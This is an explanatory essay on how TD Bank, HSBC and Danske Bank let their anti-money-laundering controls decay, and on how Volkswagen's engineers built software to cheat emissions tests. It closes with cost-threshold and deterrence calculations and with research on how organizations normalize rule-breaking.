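The largest gap in TD Bank's monitoring predated its flat budget. From about 2011, the bank's software did not screen most checks, transfers between accounts at the bank, or domestic payments through the ACH network, which carries wages and bill payments. Between January 2018 and April 2024, 92% of the bank's transactions, worth $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored.

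Most of that $18.3 trillion was probably legitimate. It covers 14.6 billion transactions averaging about $1,250, and many must have been wages and household bills. FinCEN identified about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions that TD Bank should have reported, less than 0.01% of the total. The true amount could be much higher. TD Bank must pay an outside consultant to search its past transactions for others it should have reported, and the results are due by April 2027.

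Staff knew about the gap by 2012, when the bank raised its rating of the laundering risk in ACH payments, largely because it was not monitoring them. Employees then proposed new monitoring scenarios, but an executive rejected the proposal. Another employee tried in 2019 and 2020, also without success.

Some of the monitoring the bank did add was almost useless. In 2017 TD Bank began offering Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, but did not screen Zelle payments until 2020. It then added them to two scenarios meant for wire transfers, which raised an alert when a customer received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. Because the bank capped each customer's Zelle activity at $10,000 in thirty days, hardly anyone could trigger an alert. In July 2021 executives told the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, that TD Bank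 was monitoring Zelle with scenarios, which was true only in a literal sense. Later that year the bank shelved work on a scenario designed for Zelle because it was not "an exposed risk or regulatory need".

The head of the anti-laundering program blamed old technology for the lack of new scenarios, with some justification. A software upgrade that the bank expected to finish in October 2017 lasted until December 2019, and the bank froze its scenarios in the meantime. It froze them again when it decided to replace the system. But the flat budget probably made the technical problems worse. FinCEN found that the bank refused a request for more computer memory during the upgrade because of the cost. TD Bank also admitted that it set up no effective manual checks to make up for the missing scenarios.

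### Ten years of warnings

In 2013 the OCC and FinCEN fined TD Bank $37.5 million for failing to promptly report roughly $900 million in suspicious activity linked to a Ponzi scheme. In 2015 the OCC told the bank to monitor its high-risk customers more closely. TD Bank started a project to develop new monitoring scenarios, paused it in 2016 for lack of resources, briefly revived it, and paused it again in 2017, partly because of "cost". Executives told OCC examiners in 2017, 2018 and 2019 that the scenarios were in development, but the bank never introduced them.

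The bank's internal auditors found in 2018 that it was using an outdated list of high-risk countries. In 2020 they found that many reviews of its scenarios had been outstanding since 2017. Three outside consultants reported other weaknesses between 2018 and 2021.

In February 2018 another American bank settled a Department of Justice case brought partly because it had stopped testing its alert thresholds. In these tests, staff examine payments just below the limit that triggers an alert to see whether any are suspicious. A senior anti-laundering executive at TD Bank assured an oversight committee that, unlike that bank, TD did "a lot of analysis" below each threshold. But TD had effectively stopped these tests by the beginning of 2018, and it tested only one of its roughly forty monitoring scenarios between 2018 and 2022.

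### Three laundering networks

Da Ying Sze and his associates moved about $474 million through TD Bank between January 2018 and February 2021. He deposited cash in accounts held in other people's names, sometimes more than $1 million in a day, and quickly withdrew it as bank checks and wire transfers. Sze had tried many banks and said that TD Bank had by far the most permissive rules. He gave its employees more than $57,000 in gift cards. The bank filed 564 reports on his cash transactions that did not name him as the person making them.

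Branch staff could see what was happening. In February 2021 an employee noticed that the network had bought more than $1 million in bank checks with cash in one day, and asked a colleague how that was not money laundering. The colleague replied, "oh it 100% is." Some employees filed internal reports about Sze's activity, but the team that received the reports was short of staff and wanted fewer of them. From August 2020 the team could tell branches not to report a customer again unless the unusual activity changed or continued beyond 60 days. Several employees who received this instruction about Sze's network assumed the bank accepted the activity. Throughout 2020 a senior executive received reports that highlighted the network's purchases. She said she had not read them carefully because she thought other executives were getting them too, but she was the only recipient.

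A second network, which posed as a jewelry and precious metals business, moved about $123 million between March 2021 and March 2023. Its main account took in over $122 million in cash without triggering an automated alert. In 2011, the bank had switched off a scenario for business cash that would have raised about 161 alerts on that account and another 271 on business accounts that Sze's network controlled. Few cases show so directly what a missing control would have caught, although the bank might have left the alerts in its backlog.

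A third network used debit cards to withdraw more than $39 million from cash machines in Colombia. Five TD Bank employees took bribes to open accounts for people who laundered money this way. The bank's own analysts had identified the method in 2019 and recommended staff training and a search for insiders. Over the next eighteen months the bank adopted none of their recommendations. It abandoned changes to its branch rules because they would have required more staff and might have harmed the "customer experience". Withdrawals in Colombia from TD Bank accounts rose from $28.6 million in 2018 to $151.8 million in 2021.

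The amounts for the three networks add up to about $636 million, somewhat less than the total of $671 million in the same statement.

Employees joked about this on the bank's messaging system. In October 2021 a manager in the anti-laundering group told a colleague that "the bad guys" saw the bank as an "easy target", and listed its old scenarios and slow technology as reasons. Two other employees wondered why the worst customers banked there, and one said "we are convenient", a reference to the bank's slogan, "America's Most Convenient Bank".

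### Money saved and money earned

When the prosecutor Nicole Argentieri announced the plea in *Principal Deputy Assistant Attorney General Nicole M. Argentieri Delivers Remarks*, she said that TD Bank had "placed profits over compliance". The evidence is mainly about profit from lower spending. The facts TD Bank admitted include no estimate of its income from launderers, like the one Meta made for banned ads, and no decision to keep a customer for the fees. Some launderers paid the bank little. Certain accounts let them withdraw cash in Colombia without bank charges, and Sze sometimes used personal accounts because they had fewer fees.

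TD Bank was also slow to remove customers it had already decided to drop. For much of the period, one employee handled thousands of account-closure requests a year. Between 2018 and 2021, closing an account took nearly four months on average, and the customers moved another $5.16 billion before their accounts were closed. Understaffing is a better explanation for the delay than a desire to keep their business, because the bank itself had ordered the closures.

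Income probably mattered indirectly. Executives who worried about the "customer experience" may have feared that stricter checks would drive away honest customers. The Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* describes a bank that put growth and customer experience ahead of compliance. A flat compliance budget also made growth more profitable, because new customers brought in revenue without raising compliance costs.

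TD Bank's penalties came to more than $3.09 billion after the agencies credited some payments against each other, according to Jonathan Rusch, a compliance scholar writing for NYU. The criminal fine and forfeiture made up about $1.89 billion of the total before those credits. The settlements also imposed independent monitors and a cap on the bank's US assets. TD Bank replaced the executive in charge of US compliance and nearly doubled its anti-money-laundering staff in the six months to May 2024, but by then it was already under investigation.

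### HSBC and a country rated as low risk

HSBC's American bank exempted some customers from monitoring, and it wrongly included those in Mexico. In 2012 HSBC signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file charges but postpone pursuing them while the company keeps to agreed terms. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2012) sets out the facts HSBC admitted.

HSBC Bank USA sorted countries into four categories of money-laundering risk. It set its software to skip wire transfers from customers in the two lowest-risk groups of countries, unless the bank had classified the individual customer as high-risk. From at least 2006 until May 2009, the bank put Mexico in the lowest category, so it did not screen more than $670 billion in transfers from its sister bank, HSBC Mexico. The US State Department had listed Mexico as a primary concern for money laundering as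 early as March 2000, and many of HSBC's US compliance officers and executives knew about this and later warnings. At least $881 million in drug money passed through the bank undetected.

HSBC Bank USA also bought more than $9.4 billion in paper dollars from HSBC Mexico between July 2006 and December 2008. In April 2006 FinCEN had warned that traffickers were smuggling cash into Mexico, then returning it to the United States. Within months HSBC Bank USA stopped its monthly monitoring of the cash it bought from sister banks. One or two compliance officers were responsible for the transactions of 500 to 600 customers of the banknote business.

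Cost-cutting explains much of this. From 2003 to 2006, HSBC Bank USA was under a formal agreement with its regulators to improve its controls. In 2007, senior executives froze the number of anti-laundering staff to cut costs and raise the return on shareholders' money. By March 2008, four employees were reviewing 13,000 to 15,000 alerts a month, which left them about three minutes for each. HSBC later had about 430 people doing the same work. The bank's low risk rating for Mexico also reduced the number of alerts that the understaffed department had to review, but the bank did not admit to choosing the rating for that reason.

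There is more evidence at HSBC Mexico that managers wanted to keep the customers. Senior business executives repeatedly overruled an internal committee that recommended closing suspicious accounts. In July 2007 a senior compliance officer at HSBC's headquarters complained that the committee kept "rubber-stamping unacceptable risks" whenever someone from the business side wrote "a nice letter". In February 2008 Mexican officials told HSBC Mexico's chief executive about a recording in which a drug lord recommended the bank for laundering money. HSBC Mexico sent more paper dollars to the United States that year than ever before. It was the first bank in Mexico to stop accepting dollar cash, but it did so only after the Mexican regulator raised its concerns with the HSBC group's chief executive in November 2008. It is unclear how much the bank earned from the suspicious customers.

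HSBC's headquarters knew about the problems in Mexico but did not tell its American bank, which learned of them only in 2010. This partly excuses the American staff, but they had the public warnings.

Prosecutors alleged that HSBC Mexico was the cartels' preferred bank and that traffickers packed cash in boxes made to fit its branches' teller windows. HSBC agreed not to contest these allegations, which is weaker than admitting them. It paid $1.9 billion in all, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *HSBC to pay $1.9 billion to settle U.S. money-laundering case*, and clawed back bonuses from compliance officials.

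### Danske Bank's most profitable customers

At Danske Bank's Estonian branch, the highest-risk customers were also the most profitable. Danske, the largest bank in Denmark, acquired the Estonian business in 2007, including a group of customers who lived outside the country, many of them in Russia and other former Soviet states. These non-residents produced more than half of the branch's profits over its lifetime, according to the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* that Danske accepted when it pleaded guilty in 2022. The branch had only 3,000 to 4,000 of these customers at any time. It took almost no credit risk on them, so Danske had to set aside little capital. By the end of 2013, the branch held 44% of all non-resident deposits in Estonian banks, up from 27% in 2007.

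The branch attracted these customers by letting them move large sums with very little scrutiny, and some employees set up shell companies for them for a "consulting fee". Danske's headquarters had planned to move the branch onto the group's computer system, which would have let it monitor the payments, but it canceled the move in 2008 because it would "simply be too expensive". Danske therefore also saved money on controls, but in its case the saving protected a profitable business.

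Warnings came almost as soon as Danske took over. In 2007 Russia's central bank told Danske about suspicious transactions worth billions of rubles a month. That year Estonia's financial supervisor found that the branch's written policies mostly complied with the law but the branch followed them only "formally". According to Eesti Pank, Estonia's central bank, the supervisor reported its findings to the Danish authorities in 2007, 2009, 2012, 2013 and 2014.

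Bruun & Hjejle, the law firm that investigated the affair for Danske, concluded that headquarters had long believed the branch's controls were adequate. Some evidence supports this. Internal reports before 2014 were mostly reassuring, and in 2013 executives at the branch discussed how to "camouflage" the non-resident business from headquarters. One wrote that what mattered was "how we look in this case, not how it really is". But the firm also found that Danske missed a real opportunity in 2007 to discover the problem.

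In December 2013 a senior employee at the branch reported that non-resident customers were using shell companies and false documents, and might be laundering money. He warned that the branch "may itself have committed a criminal offense". Danske sent internal auditors, who confirmed within days that some customers were shell companies with false or insufficient information on file. One auditor called the findings a "fire raging". An outside firm then identified 17 shortcomings, including the lack of any automated monitoring. By April 2014 headquarters had good evidence that much of the whistleblower's warning was right.

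Danske did little with this evidence. In May 2014 it hired an investigation firm, but it canceled the contract after two senior executives objected, partly because they feared more "drama". It did not investigate the branch's employees until the press reported on the case in 2017, and it did not tell any government authority about the allegations until the end of that year. One manager wrote that the whistleblower had been "smart enough" to get protection for his own crimes.

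In June 2014 an executive proposed to the board that Danske wind down the non-resident business in a controlled way. The chief executive argued that a hurried exit could lower the price if Danske sold its Baltic operations. The executive who made the proposal later recalled him also saying there was "a lot of money" in the non-resident business. This is one person's recollection, and that person had an interest in how the meeting looked afterwards, but it fits the profit figures and the concern about the sale price. It is better evidence of an income motive than anything TD Bank admitted, because the Danske executives already knew about the suspicious customers when they discussed what the business was worth. Danske passed about another $40 billion in non-resident payments through the United States between 2014 and 2016.

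Danske pleaded guilty to conspiring to defraud American banks, not to money laundering. It lied to them about its customers and controls so they would keep handling its dollar payments, about $160 billion between 2007 and 2016. Bruun & Hjejle put the total flow through the non-residents' accounts, in all currencies, at about €200 billion from 2007 to 2015. By September 2018 the investigators had examined about 6,200 customers and found the vast majority suspicious. They expected a large part of the payments to be suspicious too, but had no accurate estimate, and suspicious payments are not necessarily criminal.

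The law firm declined to call its investigation impartial or fully independent because it also advised Danske on other matters. That is a reason for caution about its conclusion that the board, chairman and chief executive had not breached their legal duties to the bank. Its criticisms of Danske are more credible, since it had no obvious reason to exaggerate them.

Danske agreed to forfeit $2.059 billion, although the Department of Justice counted about $850 million of the bank's payments to other authorities toward that sum. Danske Bank (2022) said it "fully accepts the findings and apologises unreservedly".

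Even in the first half of 2015, more than a year after the whistleblower's first report, the branch seems to have planned to keep most of its non-resident customers. It began closing their accounts in earnest later that year, after the Estonian supervisor issued a highly critical report and the last bank clearing the branch's dollar payments ended the relationship.

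## How did Volkswagen cheat on emissions for almost a decade?

Engineers at the German carmaker Volkswagen wrote software to get around a control, and their managers approved it, whereas TD Bank's executives let a control decay by refusing to pay for it. Between 2009 and 2015, Volkswagen sold about 585,000 diesel cars in the United States that met pollution limits during official tests but exceeded them on the road. Every engine had a label stating that the car met the rules, and Volkswagen advertised the cars as "clean diesel". The company pleaded guilty in 2017, and most of what follows comes from the facts it admitted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*.

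### Two demands on one engine

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs and help form smog. In 1998 the United States adopted much stricter limits on these gases, which new cars had to meet in full by the 2007 model year. A carmaker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell a new model in the United States, and separate approval from the California Air Resources Board (CARB) to sell it in California.

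Volkswagen badly wanted to sell diesel cars to Americans. In 2006 its engineers were designing a 2.0-liter diesel engine for the American market, and the managers in charge realized that they could not produce one that both met the new emissions limit and attracted enough buyers.

Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi faced this conflict with its larger, 3.0-liter engine. The cars cleaned their exhaust with AdBlue, a mixture of urea and water. Using enough of it all the time would have required a bigger tank, leaving less room in the trunk. Using less also let drivers go further between services. Audi's engineers therefore set the software to inject less AdBlue in normal driving than during a test. The cars met the emissions limit in the laboratory, but they could not meet it all the time and still have the features that Volkswagen thought would sell them.

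### How the car recognized a test

To test a car's emissions, regulators run it on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays still. The car follows a fixed schedule of speeds, which the EPA publishes. A fixed schedule makes results comparable between cars, but it also makes the test easy to recognize. Volkswagen's software ran the emissions controls at full strength when the car's movements matched one of the schedules, and made them much less effective the rest of the time. On the road, some cars emitted up to about 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

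The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* defines a defeat device as anything that bypasses, defeats or disables a required part of a car's emissions controls. It can be hard to tell what qualifies, because many cars have software that adjusts the controls for temperature or speed, and the law permits some reductions, for example to protect the engine from damage. The manufacturer must describe and justify each of these functions when it applies for a certificate. Engineers can honestly disagree about how much protection an engine needs, but checking whether the car is being tested does nothing to protect the engine.

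### From a borrowed function to a better one

Volkswagen's engineers took the idea from Audi, which already had software with two modes. In May 2006, one of them emailed colleagues to warn that Audi's function was "pure" cycle-beating, meaning it existed to beat the test, and that they could "absolutely not" use it in its current form for the American project.

That fall other engineers, backed by their immediate supervisors, objected to the device and took the matter to the head of engine development for the Volkswagen brand. They explained the device's purpose and design to him at a meeting in November. He decided to go ahead with it and told those present, in substance, not to get caught.

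In March 2007 Volkswagen's staff met the EPA and CARB and described the planned emissions controls in detail, but left out the defeat device. James Liang, an engineer who attended and later pleaded guilty, admitted he had known they were deceiving the officials, according to Equipo Nizkor's *Text of the plea agreement* (2016). Technical problems caused further arguments inside Volkswagen that year, and after a contentious meeting in October, the new head of engine development let the project continue, although he knew the cars could pass only by cheating. Six weeks later he emailed colleagues photographs of himself with California's governor at an event promoting "green diesel".

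Volkswagen put the device in the first cars, from the 2009 model year, and in a second generation of the engine in about 2011. Each year it certified to the regulators that the new models complied.

In 2012, parts began to fail in customers' cars. Engineers suspected that the software was leaving the cars in test mode on the road, and that the extra work of cleaning the exhaust was wearing out the parts. In July they explained this to two senior managers, using a document that showed how the software worked. Both managers told them to destroy it.

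The engineers could have stopped the failures by fitting more durable parts, or by making the cars leave test mode sooner, which would have increased pollution. Instead, they improved the cheating software. The cars would now start in road mode and switch to test mode only when they detected a test. To detect tests more reliably, the software would check whether the steering wheel was being turned, since nobody steers a car on a dynamometer. Some employees again raised concerns and asked their superiors to decide. A senior manager approved the steering-wheel check in April 2013. Volkswagen later used routine maintenance to add it to cars already on the road, and told their owners that the update was an improvement.

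Parts of this history resemble the drift at the banks. The engineers adapted something that already existed, carried it over from one engine to the next, and by 2013 were treating it as a component that needed repair. Admitting the truth also became more expensive over time, because the fines would depend on the number of cars. But the deception was deliberate from the beginning. TD Bank's executives could tell themselves that new software would soon fix their monitoring, but Volkswagen's managers had no comparable excuse. Their engineers had told them the device's purpose more than a year before the first cars went on sale.

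### Eighteen months of false explanations

Researchers at West Virginia University showed that Volkswagen's diesel cars polluted more on the road than in the laboratory. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organization, had commissioned them to measure the emissions of three diesel cars in ordinary driving, using portable equipment. Two were Volkswagens, which emitted nitrogen oxides at up to about 40 times the limit. Some Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014.

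The study did not reveal the software, and the large gap could have had an innocent cause, such as a faulty part. CARB, working with the EPA, therefore asked Volkswagen to explain the gap and ran further tests. Volkswagen set up a task force to prepare the answers. Senior managers decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate. In April the task force gave one of these managers a presentation that included the fines per vehicle Volkswagen might face if regulators discovered the software.

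In October 2014, Volkswagen employees told CARB that driving patterns and technical problems explained the results. In early 2015, the company recalled cars for a supposed fix. According to Liang's plea, the update reduced some cars' emissions on the road but left the defeat device in place. Audi's staff told CARB in March 2015 that the 3.0-liter cars did not have the same problem, and CARB approved the next year's models the following day.

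The regulators made more progress when they threatened to refuse certificates for the 2016 models. Managers prepared for a meeting with CARB on August 19, 2015, by approving a script that still concealed the device. At the meeting, an employee disobeyed instructions and told the officials that some cars treated their exhaust differently on the dynamometer than on the road. On September 3, a manager formally admitted to the defeat device on Volkswagen's behalf, pretending he had only just learned of it. The EPA made the case public on September 18.

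Even then, the company admitted cheating only with the smaller engine. When the EPA accused it in November of cheating with the 3.0-liter engine as well, Volkswagen replied that no software in those cars altered emissions "in a forbidden manner". Audi's representatives admitted 17 days later that at least one function was a defeat device.

### The deleted files

At the end of August, while Volkswagen was preparing its admission, the legal team at its American subsidiary drafted an order telling staff to preserve relevant documents. An in-house lawyer in Germany told engineers that the order was coming and that they should check what they had. Several took this as advice to delete files before it arrived. About 40 Volkswagen and Audi employees deleted thousands of documents, and some asked an outside engineering firm that had worked on the software to do the same. One senior manager obtained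 a hard drive containing managers' emails from a colleague's office and later asked his assistant to throw it away.

Volkswagen reported the deletions to prosecutors and recovered many of the files. That is partly why the admitted facts are detailed, but the files it did not recover may have included evidence about who else knew.

### Penalties and verdicts

A federal court convicted Volkswagen of conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods using false statements. Prosecutors calculated a minimum fine of about $17.1 billion under the sentencing guidelines. They reduced it by roughly 20% because the company had cooperated, then subtracted $11 billion it was already paying to customers and an environmental fund, which left a fine of $2.8 billion. The court also put Volkswagen on probation for three years under an independent monitor, former Deputy Attorney General Larry Thompson,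 according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests*.

The company paid another $1.5 billion in civil penalties. Earlier settlements over the cars and their pollution came to $14.7 billion for the smaller engine and $1 billion for the larger, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. This brought the American total to about $20 billion, or some $34,000 for each car. The engineering firm IAV, which helped design and test the software, agreed to plead guilty and pay the Department of Justice $35 million.

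American prosecutors indicted six managers and employees in January 2017, in addition to Liang. They had arrested one of them, Oliver Schmidt, in Miami and believed the other five were in Germany. The indictment identifies Jens Hadler as the head of engine development who let the project continue in October 2007. It names Heinz-Jakob Neusser as one of the two managers who heard about the device in July 2012 and encouraged staff to keep hiding it.

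Both men later stood trial in Braunschweig, Germany. On May 26, 2025, after almost four years, the court convicted them and two other former managers of fraud. It sentenced Hadler to four and a half years in prison over the sale of more than two million cars. Hanno Jelden, a former top engineer, received two years and seven months over the sale of nearly three million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025). Neusser, the highest-ranking of the four, received a suspended sentence of one year and three months.

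The fourth defendant, a former head of department, received a suspended sentence of one year and ten months. He was the first Volkswagen employee to admit the fraud to the American authorities, according to dpa-AFX's *Urteil zur Dieselaffäre* (2025). The court held each defendant responsible from the moment he learned of the software, so it convicted the former department head despite his later admission.

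These verdicts are under appeal and not yet final. Four more trials are under way in Braunschweig. The last of them opened on November 24, 2026, against six former managers and employees, with hearings scheduled until December 2028. Prosecutors say that case involves more than nine million vehicles, about fifteen times the number in the American case (Ostfriesen-Zeitung, *Abschließender VW-Dieselprozess in Braunschweig begonnen*). Other suspects have avoided trial by paying, including a former head of Volkswagen's American subsidiary, who reportedly paid €48,500 (Ostfriesen-Zeitung, *VW-Dieselskandal*).

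### Was it a small group of engineers?

The facts Volkswagen later admitted show that managers knew about the cheating, although the company at first blamed a small group of engineers. Engineers did write the software, but engineers also raised objections in 2006 and again before the 2013 update, and both times someone senior told them to proceed. The manager who approved the update ran engine development for the whole group and, from July 2013, was in charge of about 10,000 employees. Most of the company's employees had nothing to do with the software, but people in quality management, at Audi and at IAV also took part. By January 2017 Volkswagen itself had dismissed, suspended or disciplined 17 people over the affair.

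The Braunschweig court did not accept the company's account either. The presiding judge, Christian Schütz, said that many people had developed the engines, dividing the work among themselves in a very hierarchical system, and that some of those with key roles had never faced charges. The four defendants had called themselves scapegoats. The court found them guilty but agreed that they were not solely responsible.

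It is still unclear how senior the people who knew about the cheating were. The managers in the American statement of facts all ranked below the group's management board. That doesn't clear the board, because Volkswagen and the prosecutors agreed on the statement as part of a settlement, and by its own account it omits some of what they knew. In calculating the fine, the prosecutors assumed that high-level personnel had taken part in the offense, condoned it or deliberately ignored it. Volkswagen did not adopt that analysis but agreed not to contest it.

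Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive, resigned within days of the scandal breaking and denies responsibility. German prosecutors allege that he knew of the illegal software by May 2014 (Connor, 2025, *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal*). No court has ruled on this, because the judges have provisionally halted his trial, finding him unfit to attend. Rupert Stadler, who ran Audi, admitted a role in the scandal under a plea deal in 2023, but his lawyer read out a statement that he had not known the cars were manipulated (Webb, 2023, *Ex-Audi CEO Stadler Admits Role In Emissions Scandal For Plea Agreement*). Schütz said that some witnesses had deliberately given false or vague evidence because they were involved themselves, and prosecutors have opened 34 cases over false testimony.

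### Cheating the test itself

Meta and the banks could enforce the rules a little more strictly and give up only some of their income from rule-breaking customers. Volkswagen broke the rules itself, and its choice was closer to all or nothing. Its managers knew that if they disclosed the device, regulators would refuse the certificates and the company could not sell any of these cars in the United States. This may explain why they kept lying for so long after the road tests.

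Volkswagen also deceived the official test, so stricter enforcement of the same kind would have achieved little. If the EPA had halved the limit, engineers could have adjusted the test mode and left the road mode alone. Running the same test more often would only have produced more passes. Meta's cleanup of its Ad Library spared users some scams, but Volkswagen's cleaner mode did not reduce pollution on the road. The researchers in West Virginia got a more accurate result because they measured the cars in conditions that the software treated as ordinary driving. Under its 2017 settlement with the EPA, Volkswagen had to test its own cars with the same type of portable equipment.

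## How does the drift happen, and how can it be told from honest error?

Volkswagen's managers knew they were cheating before the first cars went on sale. At Meta and the banks, staff mostly made smaller choices, such as how certain to be before closing an account or how many analysts to hire, and each could look like an ordinary business decision. Two short calculations show why such choices tend to become more lenient as violators bring in more income and fines stay small. Research on organizations helps explain how people go along with this without thinking of themselves as dishonest.

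### The cheapest threshold

A company that suspects a customer of breaking its rules can make two mistakes. If it bans an honest customer, it loses that customer's business and may have to deal with an appeal, at a cost of F. If it keeps a violator, it has to handle complaints and may lose other customers, at a cost of M.

Let p be the probability that the customer is a violator. If the company bans the customer, there is a 1 − p chance that the customer was honest, so the expected cost is (1 − p)F. If it does nothing, the expected cost is pM. Banning is therefore cheaper when

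pM > (1 − p)F.

Adding pF to both sides gives p(F + M) > F, so the company should ban the customer when

p > F / (F + M).

The right-hand side is the enforcement threshold, which is 50% if the two mistakes cost the same. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) covers a more general version in which correct decisions can also have costs.

Meta banned advertisers only when it put the probability that they were violators at 95% or more. A company that chooses this threshold to minimize its expected costs is treating one wrongful ban as 19 times as costly as one missed violator. If F is the cost of a wrongful ban and M is the cost of a missed violator, the threshold that minimizes expected cost is F / (F + M), and setting this to 0.95 gives F = 19M.

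Meta may never have made this calculation, and it could have had other reasons for a high threshold. It may have distrusted its software. If only 80% of the advertisers that the software rated 95% likely to be frauds really were frauds, the implied ratio would be four to one. Meta also charged extra to suspected advertisers who fell below the threshold, and a company with a milder measure available has less need to ban people.

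The threshold depends strongly on whose losses the company counts. Suppose a wrongful ban costs an advertising platform $1,900 and a missed scammer costs it $100, which gives a threshold of 95%. The missed scammer also takes $5,600 from victims. If the platform includes their losses, M rises to $5,700 and the threshold falls to 25%. If it also includes the $1,900 in sales that an honest advertiser loses from a wrongful ban, F rises to $3,800 and the threshold rises to 40%. The platform should therefore ban many advertisers that it would keep if it counted only its own losses.

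Suppose the platform again counts only its own losses, but subtracts what the scammer pays for ads. A scammer who spends $60 reduces the platform's net loss from $100 to $40, which raises the threshold to 98%. If the scammer spends $100, the net loss is zero and the threshold reaches 100%. Above that, the platform makes money even from advertisers it is certain are frauds. Elkan calls a set of costs reasonable only if each mistake costs more than the correct decision, but here leaving the scammer up costs the platform less than a ban. This is the simplest way violating revenue weakens enforcement.

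Meta's priorities in 2022 show how a company can choose which scams to fight mostly by considering its own losses. The Reuters articles collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* report that Meta told staff to concentrate on scammers who impersonated celebrities and major brands. According to a document from that year, these scams could upset advertisers and public figures, and so reduce user engagement and revenue. A fake investment scheme that didn't impersonate anyone famous might cost Meta less even if it ruined more people.

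### When a fine is cheaper than compliance

Regulators can raise the cost of leniency by fining the company. The economist Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, analyzed lawbreaking as a choice between gains and expected penalties. In a simplified version of his condition, someone breaks a rule when

G > qS,

where G is the gain from breaking it, q is the probability of a penalty and S is the size of the penalty. Becker's own version also allows for people's attitudes to risk, since someone who dreads a large loss needs less deterring.

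Suppose a marketplace could remove nearly all its counterfeits by inspecting sellers' stock. Inspections would cost $12 million a year, and the marketplace would lose $8 million in commission from the counterfeiters, so not inspecting saves it $20 million a year. Regulators fine such marketplaces $40 million, but each has only a one in four chance of being fined in any year, so the expected penalty is $10 million a year. Regulators would have to more than double either the fine or the chance of imposing it to make inspecting the cheaper choice.

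Meta's documents described fines for scam ads as certain, but the company expected to pay far less in fines than it earned from the ads. Volkswagen's penalties eventually came to much more per car than most cars cost, but that did not deter managers who seem to have thought they would not be caught.

Becker's condition treats the company as one person, but the people who gain are often not the ones who pay. An executive who holds down spending this year may get a bonus for it. The fine comes years later, after the executive has left, and falls mostly on shareholders. TD Bank began enforcing its flat budget in 2014 and pleaded guilty in 2024. For an executive who expected to leave before then, the penalty was close to zero.

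### How people get used to leniency

Most employees respond to what their managers reward rather than calculating expected fines, and preventing crime is hard to reward because nobody can see the frauds that did not happen. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, analyzes this problem with a mathematical model of a worker who has several tasks. If an employer pays a large bonus for the task it can measure, the worker puts less effort into the others, and the employer may do better to pay a flat salary. One of their examples is a teacher paid by test results who neglects whatever the tests leave out. The result holds only if the tasks compete for the same time and attention, as enforcement and cost-cutting usually do.

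TD Bank fits the model well. On earnings calls, managers told investors approvingly that "expenses have been relatively stable". FinCEN concluded that the bank's pay system seemed to discourage the head of its US anti-money-laundering program from spending what the program needed. The bank neither admitted nor denied this finding. In 2016, while running the investigations unit, that person reported that it was more than a dozen employees short, and then recommended waiting before hiring any.

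In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how a group can come to accept something it would once have treated as a warning, which she called the normalization of deviance. She used NASA's records and interviews to reconstruct the years before 1986, when rubber seals in a booster rocket failed and the space shuttle Challenger broke apart, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights. They analyzed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and flew again, and each safe return made the next damaged seal look more normal.

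Vaughan first suspected that managers had broken safety rules to keep to the launch schedule, but she concluded that they had largely followed the rules. Her work is therefore a reason not to assume greed whenever an organization ignores a danger. Her explanation fits TD Bank, which switched off its scenarios for business cash as a temporary measure and left them off for eleven years. It fits Volkswagen less well, because engineers there said plainly at the start that the software was for cheating.

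A company can also keep good written rules that its employees don't follow in their daily work. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organizations adopt many formal procedures because outsiders expect them, then avoid inspecting the work too closely so that the procedures and the work don't conflict. They supported the argument with examples from schools, hospitals and businesses, but did not test it with new data. TD Bank is a good later example. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank US Holding Company* (2024), prosecutors said that parts of the bank's anti-money-laundering program "appeared adequate on paper". The bank had a qualified compliance officer, written policies and some working controls, but its software left most transactions unscreened.

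In *Ethical Fading* (2004), the psychologists Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick argued that people hide the moral side of a decision from themselves, partly by using euphemisms and describing the choice as a matter of business. Some of their evidence came from a role-playing experiment they had published in 1999, in which participants ran factories whose industry had agreed to reduce its emissions. Participants who faced weak inspections and small fines cooperated less than those who faced no penalties, and were more likely to think of the choice as a business decision.

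Becker's condition doesn't predict that result, since under it even a small fine should deter a little. If the result holds outside the laboratory, a small fine can be worse than none, because it leads people to treat a duty as something they can pay to ignore. But a role-playing exercise is weak evidence about executives. Phrases such as "revenue guardrail" and "flat cost paradigm" leave out the victims, but so does most office language, and they don't prove that anyone had stopped thinking about right and wrong.

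### An experiment on bankers' honesty

A less charitable theory is that some industries make their employees dishonest. *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, a 2014 paper by the economists Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal, reported an experiment that seemed to support this. They recruited 128 employees of a large international bank, who had worked in banking for an average of 11.5 years. They asked a randomly chosen group seven questions about their jobs, such as which bank employed them, and asked the others about things like how much television they watched.

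Each participant then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online. Each winning toss was worth about $20, and participants knew in advance whether heads or tails would win. To make the task competitive, the researchers paid participants only if their winnings at least matched those of a randomly chosen person from an earlier trial. Nobody could tell whether a particular banker had lied, but an honest group should report winning about half its tosses.

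The bankers who had answered questions about television reported winning 51.6% of the time, close enough to half to be chance. Those who had thought about their jobs reported winning 58.2% of the time, and the researchers estimated that about a quarter of them had cheated. The researchers found no significant effect when they repeated the experiment with 133 employees from other industries, or with 222 students whom they reminded of banking. They concluded that banking culture weakened people's honesty.

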